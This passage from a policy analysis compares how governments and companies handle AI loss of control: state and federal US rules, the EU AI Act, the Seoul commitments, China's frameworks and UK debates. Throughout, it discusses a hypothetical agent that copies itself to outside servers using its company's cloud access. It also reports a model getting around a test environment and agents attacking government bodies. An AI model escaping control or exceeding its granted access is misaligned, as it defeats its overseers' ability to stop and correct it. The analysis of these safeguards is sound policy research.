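Fear of losing a race explains more, because it is a reason to oppose federal duties as well as state ones. It is a serious argument against a rule that delays a release for months while a Chinese competitor carries on. It is a much weaker argument against a duty to report test results, because the Commerce Department expected the reports to take few hours. Its strength is somewhere between the two against a duty for companies to be able to shut down their own servers, since building the mechanism takes engineers away from other work but need not delay a model. The better version of the argument is that small duties lead to larger ones, which seems to be the concern behind the Action Plan.

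Company pressure is harder to document in Washington than in Sacramento, where committee staff recorded which clauses the legislature cut to satisfy opponents. According to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that it was very hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules. These positions are compatible, since a national licence would end the patchwork of state rules, but OpenAI had also opposed SB 1047 in between. Brown and O'Brien report that prominent technology leaders welcomed the moratorium after Senator Ted Cruz suggested it, but their support is weaker evidence of influence than the California committee's statement.

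### South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, just before Trump returned to office. The turn against regulation affected how the government applied the law but left it in place. In Min's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, a privacy lawyer examines the draft decree that the science ministry published in September 2025. The ministry wrote that deferring fines would have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

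South Korea settled on a grace period of at least a year from January 2026. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the ministry follows a "minimum regulation" approach and will generally put off fines and investigations, except for serious social harm such as deaths or human rights violations. An agent that escaped and hurt nobody would probably not count, so the ministry might not even investigate. Besides the 10^26 threshold, the criteria for the law's safety duties include a potential broad impact on fundamental rights, and a developer could dispute whether a model that had merely copied itself met that test.

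The South Korean government was open about its economic aims. A newsletter from the legal directory Chambers describes a November 2025 roadmap for easing AI regulation as part of an effort to strengthen national competitiveness. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, published by ITIF, a Washington think tank critical of the law, reports that the state's AI budget was set to triple in 2026, to 10.1 trillion won. ITIF had asked the ministry to allow a grace period and the National Assembly to drop the computing threshold. Companies got the grace period, but the law kept the threshold.

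Competitiveness convincingly explains the weak enforcement. It is a less convincing explanation of why Article 32 does not name loss of control, because naming the risk would have cost Korean companies almost nothing. Min expects meaningful oversight of AI in South Korea to come from the privacy law, which is backed by a strong agency. If Min is right, deregulation may increase data protection law's influence over AI.

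Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The government argued that the country was behind in developing and using AI, and said it wanted to make Japan the easiest place in the world to do both. Its concern about competitiveness was about catching up rather than staying ahead. This explains why the law has no penalties better than it explains why loss of control is missing from the law's examples of risks. The law imposes no binding duties on companies, so listing that risk would not have burdened them.

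The United Kingdom fits the predicted dates more closely. Before it won the July 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the new government's first programme repeated the promise in vaguer terms. Ministers then kept postponing the bill. British newspapers reported in February 2025 that the government was reluctant to diverge from the Trump administration, and in June that it now wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright and have to wait for a later session. The government had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

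Officials had said the planned bill would address future models, so it might well have covered loss of control. But the government never published a draft, so outsiders can't know whether the bill would have named the risk, let alone required a shutdown mechanism. The copyright dispute may also explain some of the delay.

### The EU delayed its rules and kept them

The EU changed direction too. In May 2025 Kilian Gross, the head of the European Commission's AI policy unit, said that the Commission was open to amending the AI Act, according to The Washington Times (2025). The amendment that followed, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14 with its stop button. These duties now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026 for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from August 2028 instead of August 2027 for AI in regulated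 products.

EU legislators kept Article 14 and left the main duties on general-purpose models with systemic risk in force. Those duties matter more for loss of control because they apply to frontier developers. If a turn against regulation were enough to remove such provisions, we would expect the EU to have lost some of them.

One reason the AI Act survived the turn against regulation is that it is hard to repeal. The Commission has to propose repealing any part of it, and both the European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree. Biden's reporting duty, by contrast, could be revoked by a president acting alone. As in the EU, South Korea's statute survived while the government put off enforcing it. The United Kingdom had no bill, so ministers could avoid regulating by not introducing one. The effect of the turn on a provision seems to have depended largely on how far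 that provision had got towards becoming law.

Europe has few frontier developers, so competition may have given it less reason to deregulate. But California has most of the leading developers and the most to lose, and SB 53 remains in force there despite the administration's opposition. On this evidence, deregulation explains well why rules were delayed, and why they are absent where they were still executive orders or promises, but it does not explain well why a statute lacks a provision that nobody had proposed. Repeated delay could still amount to removal in practice, and Article 14 does not yet apply to anyone.

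### Absences that came before the turn

The turn against regulation after 2024 cannot explain many of the gaps, because they predate it. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act of June 2022, the Brazilian experts' draft of December 2022 and China's generative AI measures of 2023 all left out loss of control, at a time when governments were still competing to look serious about AI safety.

Competition predates the turn against regulation, so it could have kept safeguards against loss of control out of earlier laws. But Biden's order of October 2023 included loss of control in binding rules, even though the United States already had the leading developers and had been restricting exports of advanced chips to China for a year. This suggests that rivalry alone was not enough to keep loss of control out of such rules. At most, rivalry may have limited how much the order demanded, since the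 order required developers to submit reports but not to have a means of shutting their models down.

The competition explanation also fits poorly with where laws address loss of control. Kazakhstan has no frontier developers to drive away, yet its AI law does not mention loss of control, while California's does. The hope of attracting developers can't explain why some governments acted and others did not, because almost every government has that hope.

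The part of the explanation that depends on the turn against regulation fits the three US states least well, because all three enacted laws despite federal pressure. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act while Congress was still debating the moratorium, and Governor Hochul signed it eight days after Trump's order against state laws. California enacted SB 53 two months after the Action Plan. Illinois followed in July 2026, after the White House had asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development.

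The turn against regulation after 2024 may have made state AI laws weaker. CSIS finds that the most demanding state proposals failed and that those closer to industry practice became law. New York Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on removing her state's ban on risky deployment just as the Trump administration was preparing to sue states. But she was also copying California, and New York governors routinely sign bills in December, so the timing alone is weak evidence that federal pressure caused the change. The requirement that developers be able to shut down their models had disappeared earlier, when California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Biden was still president then, and his Commerce Department was asking for more reports.

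Even the clearest removal, the revocation of Biden's order, may have had a cause other than competition. Trump revoked it on the day the presidency changed parties, in an order that also rescinded many of Biden's policies on unrelated subjects, so he might have done it simply because the order was Biden's. The British delay is better evidence for competition in this one respect, because the same party made the promise and then put it off.

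## Voluntary commitments, summits and standards in place of law

While the British government postponed its AI bill, its AI Security Institute kept testing new models under voluntary agreements with developers. Such arrangements may explain why some governments do without a law. Under the substitution hypothesis, ministers face less pressure to legislate if companies have made pledges or given the government access to their models. Under the precursor hypothesis, companies try a practice voluntarily, it becomes normal in the industry, and a legislature then makes it compulsory.

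If voluntary pledges substitute for laws, laws should be missing where pledges are strongest, and officials should cite the pledges as a reason not to legislate. If voluntary texts are precursors to laws, later statutes should copy them and seldom go further. Both hypotheses also depend on whether companies keep their pledges, since a pledge that nobody keeps is a poor substitute or model for a law.

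### What governments agreed at the summits

In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU issued a joint declaration at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warns of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and of serious, even catastrophic, harm. It encourages developers to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, but sets no deadline or penalty. Under the three-level scheme, the declaration only names the risk.

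The participants included Brazil, Canada, China, Japan and South Korea. None of those countries' AI laws or bills mentions loss of control, although their governments were clearly aware of it.

The quoted phrase also appears word for word in Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act. EU negotiators settled the Act's rules on systemic risk within weeks of the summit, so they most likely took the phrase from the declaration, though both texts may have borrowed it from another source. This is good evidence that summit language can end up in a statute, although in this case it went into a recital, which is not binding.

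At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 nations went further and agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including AI that evades human oversight or copies itself, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They planned to do this before the following summit, in France. China did not join them, as the law firm Freshfields notes. The governments do not appear to have agreed on any thresholds since.

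France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India called its 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. CSIS finds that these meetings turned from safety towards sovereignty, investment and AI adoption. The US and the UK did not sign the Paris declaration, and both later removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. The main holdover from the Seoul summit was that companies had promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris meeting.

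### What companies promised in Seoul

The companies' promise is more specific than anything the governments signed. Sixteen developers made it at first, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu, and CSIS now counts 20. The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, asks each company to do four things:

- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and explain how it chose them;
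- monitor how close its models are to those thresholds;
- set out in advance what it will do if a model reaches one;
- in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risk below the threshold.

The commitments don't mention loss of control, so each company decides whether to count it as a severe risk. If the company with the escaped agent had set a threshold for self-copying, and a test had shown the agent crossing it, the company should have stopped before giving the agent access to its cloud accounts. If it had set thresholds only for biological weapons and hacking, the commitments would have made no difference. Either way, they would not have required the company to have a means of stopping the agent once it was running.

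The text also lets a company's approach "evolve", provided that the company publishes its reasons. This flexibility is reasonable in a young field, but makes it hard to tell whether a company has revised its promise or broken it.

### Whether companies kept the promise

Just after the February 2025 deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original sixteen signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker, the first check on their compliance. Ten had not publicly met every part of the commitments. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The group also found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

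Publishing a safety framework is the easiest part of the companies' Seoul promise to verify, but a framework can omit the hardest part, the conditions for halting development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 published policies and finds such conditions in eight. The other four belong to Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, which had all promised in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they couldn't contain.

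Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the research group SaferAI, assessed 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. CSIS cites SaferAI's ratings, in which the best company scored 34% and every company had "weak to very weak" risk management. A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its Seoul commitments, which are much less demanding than SaferAI's criteria.

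The most recent assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, without fixed weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. Scores run from 0 to 4.3. The winter scores in the table come from the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

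| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety framework, summer 2026 | Existential safety, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | D | F |
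| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

The last column is the most relevant to loss of control, because it covers a company's plans for AI that could match or exceed human abilities and its controls on models it uses internally. Seven of the eight companies that appear in both editions scored lower in 2026, but the institute had added two indicators and a reviewer, so the smaller changes mean little. Z.ai and Mistral had not published a safety framework about 16 months after the deadline they agreed to in Seoul.

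The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Anthropic, for example, replaced its commitment to pause with one to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors did. The Seoul text makes no exception for competitors, so a company that will stop only if its rivals stop has moved away from what it signed, even if it explained the change publicly as the text requires.

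The grades are judgements by people who mostly worry about advanced AI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk, and quotes Mistral's objection that the index penalizes open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. Such controls don't help much with loss of control, since users may choose not to add them. The institute relied largely on what companies disclose, so a secretive company with good practices would score badly. It is harder to dispute that companies weakened their pause promises, because anyone can compare the old frameworks with the new ones.

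Competition limited these promises much as it limited legislation. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a pause in frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has supported a pause. But according to the Future of Life Institute, all of them made their support conditional on companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms that each could verify.

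### China's frameworks

In China the state writes the voluntary texts. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has overseen three versions of an AI Safety Governance Framework, one released each September since 2024. The drafters work under a standards committee, TC260, and a computer emergency response centre, CNCERT-CC. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the second version also credits research laboratories, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei.

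The framework has dealt with loss of control from the start. Version 1.0 warned that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The first two closely resemble the escaped agent's behaviour. Version 2.0 added that such behaviour might follow a sudden "leap" in intelligence. It also introduced a principle of preventing loss of control. In *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), the law professor Hong Yanqing describes this principle as a guard against risks to human survival.

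Version 2.0 also proposed a remedy for extreme situations, which Sheehan and Singer quote as "circuit breakers and one-click control." A circuit breaker presumably cuts a system off automatically when something goes wrong, while one-click control lets a person do it with a single command. An appendix adds that humans should keep the final decision at critical stages. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* also lists the ability to roll back to an earlier version of a model among more than 30 safety measures.

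Framework 2.0 only recommends a measure similar to one that California's vetoed SB 1047 would have made compulsory. It doesn't appear to have led Alibaba, one of the credited companies, to publish its own safety framework, since the Future of Life Institute found none.

Version 3.0, released on 14 September 2026, focuses more on AI agents and on AI in robots and other physical machines. It is not mandatory either, but in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products. A Chinese company that ignores a regulator's benchmark probably takes a greater risk than an American company that ignores a summit pledge.

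Guidance of this kind can quickly become formal standards. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and by October 2025 some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect. Ten days after version 2.0, the committee invited organizations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the US does.

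Circuit breakers may not follow the same path as labelling, though. Sheehan and Singer also observe that control over politically sensitive content has driven most of China's binding AI rules, and labelling serves that aim directly. Version 2.0 is now almost 15 months old, and there is no known binding standard on circuit breakers.

In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents that come closer to requiring safeguards against loss of control. The Straits Times reports that they require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and that they list "operational loss of control" as a risk. A company that followed them would have had to work on blocking such behaviour before the agent escaped. But a duty to improve these abilities is weaker than a duty to have them, and the newspaper mentions no penalty.

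Doubt about the risk is unlikely to explain why China relies on non-binding texts, since its regulator has described that risk in detail and President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control. According to Geopolitechs, the government has grown more cautious about new binding rules and keeps its influence through the yearly frameworks instead. Sheehan and Singer think that China gives more weight to the benefits of developing AI than to its risks, and hopes that standards will make burdensome regulation unnecessary. On that view, China is using standards in place of law for the sake of economic development. This approach may not last, because a Foreign Ministry official told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation.

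### The American order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its Claude Mythos Preview model to the public, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. About 50 organizations got access at first, and about 200 from June, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity*. CSIS considers the decision consistent with the Seoul promise, but stresses that it was Anthropic's alone and that another company might have released the model.

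The White House then considered going beyond a promise. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's top economic adviser, said that officials were studying a process that would allow models to be released only once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)). The FDA can keep a drug off the market, so a comparable power over AI would have gone well beyond SB 53. Mythos may have sped up these plans rather than caused them. One of two anonymous sources in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said that a related plan, for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by government, was under way before Mythos appeared.

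Hassett's idea of mandatory review was dropped within the month. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that President Trump put off signing a draft order that gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, saying he worried it would harm American companies' lead over China. The order he signed on 2 June cut this to 30 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, describes the review in the earlier draft as voluntary too, and finds few other changes. Mandatory review therefore seems to have been an adviser's suggestion rather than a provision removed from a draft.

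The order directs officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security to develop a secret benchmark of hacking ability. Models above a certain level count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners (Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a release (Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026)).

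PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compares this with the Biden order that Trump revoked in 2025, but the two are only loosely similar. Biden's order required developers to submit reports, whereas Trump's lets the government examine models directly if the developer agrees. Trump's order also selects models by their hacking ability, which matters for loss of control because a model may have to break into other systems to escape. However, the agent in the example used access that its own company had given it, and it might have scored poorly on a hacking test.

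Officials met their August deadline for working out the details, but the White House would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still secret in September, so outsiders could not check whether its tests covered loss of control (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). On 29 September the White House announced another executive order and an accord with the industry on "super intelligence". The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

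Trump's stated reason for the delay in May was competition with China. He did not argue that the companies' promises made a law unnecessary. Competition therefore seems to have led to the voluntary scheme, even though the scheme looks like a substitute for law.

The scheme could also be a step towards a law. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it voluntary in form but says it builds significant institutions, and BGR reports that the industry fears the review will become mandatory. By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) was already calling it a de facto licensing system. The government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models and then similar restrictions on an OpenAI model, so a developer thinking of refusing a voluntary review also has to consider what else the government might do.

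### British access without a law

At Bletchley, several leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. By the end of 2024, the UK institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 under this arrangement. British officials therefore had access to frontier models that no British law at the time could have given them, but they had no power to delay a release, whatever they found.

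The institute can test models with published weights without permission. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got around the restrictions of the institute's test environment, according to The Straits Times. Access to closed American models depends on the developer and, increasingly, on the US government. Conner lists as an open question whether the US framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, British officials would have no legal right of access to rely on.

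The British case gives substitution some support, because ministers kept postponing the bill while the tests continued. But in November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the bill would make the agreements legally binding, which is what the precursor hypothesis predicts. The reasons newspapers gave for the delay did not include officials being satisfied with the access they already had.

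### Replacing law or preparing it

Comparing the Seoul commitments with the two most important texts of 2025 shows what lawmakers and regulators took from the companies.

| | Seoul commitments, 2024 | California's SB 53, 2025 | EU Code of Practice, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Danger thresholds | Company sets them | Company describes how it assesses dangerous capabilities | Company sets measurable risk tiers |
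| Names loss of control | No | Yes | Yes |
| Holding back a model that is too dangerous | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reporting incidents to a public authority | No | Yes | Yes |
| Being able to shut down a running model | No | No | No |
| Legal force | None | Binding on large developers | Voluntary, but a way to comply with the AI Act |

The first row is strong evidence for the precursor hypothesis. Companies were already publishing frameworks when California made them compulsory, and Stelling and colleagues observe that new legislation increasingly builds on these frameworks. Lawmakers also added to them by naming loss of control and requiring incident reports, so the voluntary texts did not strictly limit what a statute could contain.

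California's SB 53 omits the strongest promise that sixteen companies made in Seoul, though, which was not to deploy a model whose risks they could not contain. New York removed such a rule from the RAISE Act. CSIS thinks legislators probably dropped these rules because industry opposed them. OpenAI signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and a few months later opposed SB 1047, which included a ban on risky releases. OpenAI may have objected to other parts of the bill, but a ban that courts can enforce clearly burdens a company more than a promise it can revise.

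SB 53 can enforce a developer's commitments only while they remain in its framework, so a developer that weakens its promise to pause also weakens its legal duty. The European Code is firmer because it sets minimum requirements of its own.

Law also influenced voluntary practice. Biden's October 2023 order came before the Seoul commitments, and the Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Many of the same companies and experts worked on both the pledges and the laws, so the similarity between the columns is weaker evidence than it looks that the pledges caused the laws.

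The main problem with the idea that voluntary pledges took the place of law is that two places closely tied to the pledges still passed laws. California, home to most of the leading American companies that made the Seoul promise, has one of the most explicit laws on loss of control. South Korea co-hosted the summit and passed a statute within the year. If pledges removed the pressure to legislate, they should have done so in both places. The hypothesis fits the US federal government, the UK and China better, but the reasons on record there are mostly economic or diplomatic.

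The precursor hypothesis does more to explain why these laws lack a shutdown duty. Neither the Seoul commitments nor the EU Code includes a means of stopping a running model, so legislators had no common practice to make compulsory. SB 1047, which included a shutdown duty, passed both houses in California without such a precedent, but the bill's author had to defend the duty as something new.

China offers the best future test of whether voluntary texts lead to law or replace it, because its regulator has already recommended circuit breakers and one-click control. A mandatory standard based on these measures would be strong evidence that voluntary texts lead to law even on shutdown. If the measures are still only recommended after several more editions of the framework, it will be more accurate to say that China is using voluntary texts in place of law.

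## What lawmakers and ministers said about the risk

Debates, committee reports and ministers' evidence show more directly than statutes whether doubt about the risk explains why so few AI laws require safeguards against loss of control. The British Parliament's record is unusually full, and it moves from open doubt in early 2024 to alarm in the autumn of 2026. If doubt was the main obstacle, that change should have led to a law, or at least a government bill.

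Believing in the risk is different from supporting an AI law. A minister may think that an AI agent could escape but still see a law as the wrong response, and a voter may want an AI regulator because of deepfakes without ever having heard of loss of control.

### Doubt on the record

The clearest official statement of doubt came in February 2024, when the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI*. The report calls fears for human existence exaggerated and warns that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The committee thought such risks were almost certain not to materialize within three years and highly likely not to within ten. According to SCL, a British association of technology lawyers, the committee also found the government too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. It wanted ministers to pay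 more attention to AI's opportunities and near-term harms, partly so that the UK could keep pace with competitors.

Although its members doubted that AI would cause extinction, the same committee called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk models because it could not rule out lesser catastrophes. In May 2024, a House of Commons committee asked the next government to name any developer that withheld models from pre-release testing. In a statement republished by Wired-Gov, a government news site, it also said that ministers should be ready to legislate quickly if existing regulators lacked the powers they needed.

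A lawmaker can also doubt that AI will cause extinction without doubting that a company could lose control of it. A company whose agent copies itself to outside servers has lost control of that agent, even if it never does much harm. The Lords committee's timescale does not apply to an event that small, and AI agents broke into another company's systems little more than two years after the committee reported.

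Similar doubts came up in the debate over California's SB 1047. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, wrote to the bill's author in August 2024 that the bill focused heavily on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrated ones, such as misinformation and deepfakes. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li against the bill. But Li's main objection was that the bill's shutdown requirement would discourage people from building on open models, and the expert group she later helped to lead listed loss of control among the risks that deserved attention. Newsom didn't dispute the danger in his veto message either.

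Although the astronomer Martin Rees co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, he told a House of Lords debate on 4 June that talk of human extinction might be an exaggeration, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. He worried more about the breakdown or sabotage of connected systems, such as electricity grids and GPS, than about a takeover by superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He also thought the threat to these systems was harder to regulate than nuclear weapons, because building a bomb takes large, conspicuous facilities, while a cybercriminal can work unseen.

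Rees's comparison supports the case for regulating frontier developers, because training a frontier model also requires a large, conspicuous facility. The risk he worries about more overlaps with loss of control, since an AI agent loose on other people's servers could sabotage a power grid.

Other sceptics focus on who gains from regulation. SCL reports that the Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which the largest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Lord Young of Acton said in the June debate that red tape favours incumbents with compliance departments over "scrappy upstarts". This objection is reasonable against a broad licensing scheme but weaker against laws like California's, whose main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. In a December 2025 debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, a speaker who had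 worked for the communications regulator Ofcom said that leaving an industry alone doesn't protect small firms either. The speaker recalled that Britain held back from regulating the internet to support innovation, and that a few large companies then took over most of it.

Only very strong doubt about a risk justifies rejecting a cheap safeguard against it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an escape would cause $100 billion of damage, and that a shutdown mechanism would prevent half of it and cost all developers together $20 million a year. The mechanism is worth requiring if the yearly chance of an escape is above 1 in 2,500 ($20 million divided by $50 billion). A legislator who puts the chance at 1 in 100 is fairly sceptical but should still support the requirement, while one who puts it at 1 in 10,000 should not. If a duty prevented the same damage but cost a hundred times as much,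 as a long delay to every release might, the chance would have to be above 1 in 25. Moderate doubt can therefore explain why a law lacks expensive duties, but not why it doesn't mention the risk at all.

### Ministers who accepted the risk

Seventeen members spoke before the minister in the June debate on whether the UK needs a general AI bill. Rees was the only one who played down the risk of an AI takeover. The opponents of strict rules mostly talked about competition. Young said that Britain was third in the AI race and that heavy regulation would put it at a disadvantage. Lord Markham called AI a "winner-takes-all world" and thought it dangerous to accept restrictions unless every country and every terrorist group did too.

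Lord Watson of Invergowrie warned that humans would lose control once AI systems could build better AI systems by themselves. He asked why the government had dropped its 2024 promise of binding rules for the most powerful models. When Lord Harper pressed the same question, the minister, Baroness Lloyd, answered that AI has many applications and that existing regulators understand the risks in their own sectors. The government therefore wants to regulate most AI "at the point of use".

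Lloyd's answer expresses no doubt about the risk, but a policy based on it leaves out loss of control. An agent that escapes while its developer is still testing it has not reached a point of use. The health regulator would be responsible for a faulty diagnostic tool and the financial regulator for a biased credit model, but neither would be responsible for the agent.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, came closer to doubting the risk at a Commons hearing on 8 July, published as the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, quoted a government report warning that AI could cause "potentially even existential harms" if governments did not intervene. Narayan called this "a pretty low-probability scenario", but said he took it very seriously because its impact would be so high. He also named loss of control as one of the risks the AI Security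 Institute studies.

He said the government was not legislating because it already had what it wanted from a law. By his account, the UK was the only country outside the United States that could test closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, and it had gained this access through the institute's expertise, without a statute. "What is the rationale for switching from that mechanism to an alternative mechanism?" he asked, though he did not rule out a statute later.

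An official responsible for the policy publicly cited voluntary access as a reason to leave things as they were. This is better evidence that such access has replaced law than anything in the newspaper accounts of the delayed AI bill. Maynard then pointed out that the government could not stop a model's release. Narayan agreed, and argued that the country had to become resilient to these risks because it could not simply contain them. In ministerial evidence to another committee, published by UK Parliament, the government also argued that static regulation may not suit a technology that changes so quickly.

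### What surveys measure

Surveys could show whether these politicians were typical, but good surveys of legislators are scarce, and few surveys of any group ask about loss of control. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed AI researchers. For *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center put one set of questions to both the American public and AI experts. In the June debate, Lord Clement-Jones cited UK polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, but he did not give the polling's date, sample or exact wording.

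| Survey | Who answered, and when | Question | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | AI researchers, October 2023 (2,778 in all, each asked only some questions) | Chance that future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | Median 5% | Belief |
| Grace and colleagues | A different part of the same sample | Chance that human inability to control AI causes this | Median 10% | Belief |
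| Pew Research Center | 5,410 US adults, August 2024 | Whether the government will go too far in regulating AI or not far enough | 58% more worried about not far enough | Support for law |
| Pew Research Center | 1,013 AI experts in the US, August to October 2024 | Same question | 56% more worried about not far enough | Support for law |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, quoted in Hansard | UK public | Independent AI regulator with enforcement powers | 89% in favour | Support for law |

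The researchers' two medians can't both be right. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so its probability can't be higher than the total. The wording of the questions evidently affected the answers a great deal, and neither figure should be treated as precise. Both are still far above the level at which a cheap safeguard stops being worthwhile. A legislator who consulted the field in 2023 would have found disagreement but little support for ignoring the risk. In October 2026, *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), still described disputes about what the risks are and how likely they are.

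The polling figures measure support for regulation in general more than support for safeguards against loss of control. Someone who wants a regulator may be thinking of scams, jobs or children's safety, and none of these surveys included a question on whether developers should be able to shut their models down. The British figure does show that voter opposition was not the reason ministers avoided an AI bill. Clement-Jones added that 48% of the public rejected lighter rules as a way to keep pace with other countries. That is far short of 89%, so support for a regulator seems to weaken when the question mentions competition.

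Watson said in June that more than 100 MPs and peers had joined a campaign by ControlAI, a group that seeks binding rules on the most powerful models. This count, less than a tenth of the combined membership of both houses, is the nearest thing to a survey of British legislators. Because legislators chose whether to sign, it is only a minimum for the number who share the concern.

### Britain after the incidents

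Concern rose sharply in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) also describes a growing number of reports that AI agents built by American developers had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

On 8 September Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and seek an international agreement. The signatories came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).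 Fewer people signed this letter than had joined the ControlAI campaign, perhaps because a ban goes further than regulation.

Sobel's bill might do nothing about the escaped agent, because its ban applies only above a very high level of ability. Copying files to rented servers takes access and some technical skill but not superintelligence, so today's agents might manage it. Lawmakers' beliefs about the risk may have little connection to the legislation they call for. By September, Sobel chaired the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which called for an AI bill that month in a report mainly about other harms.

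The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. At the Labour Party conference, Narayan said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. According to Breese, his reasons were that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build it and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

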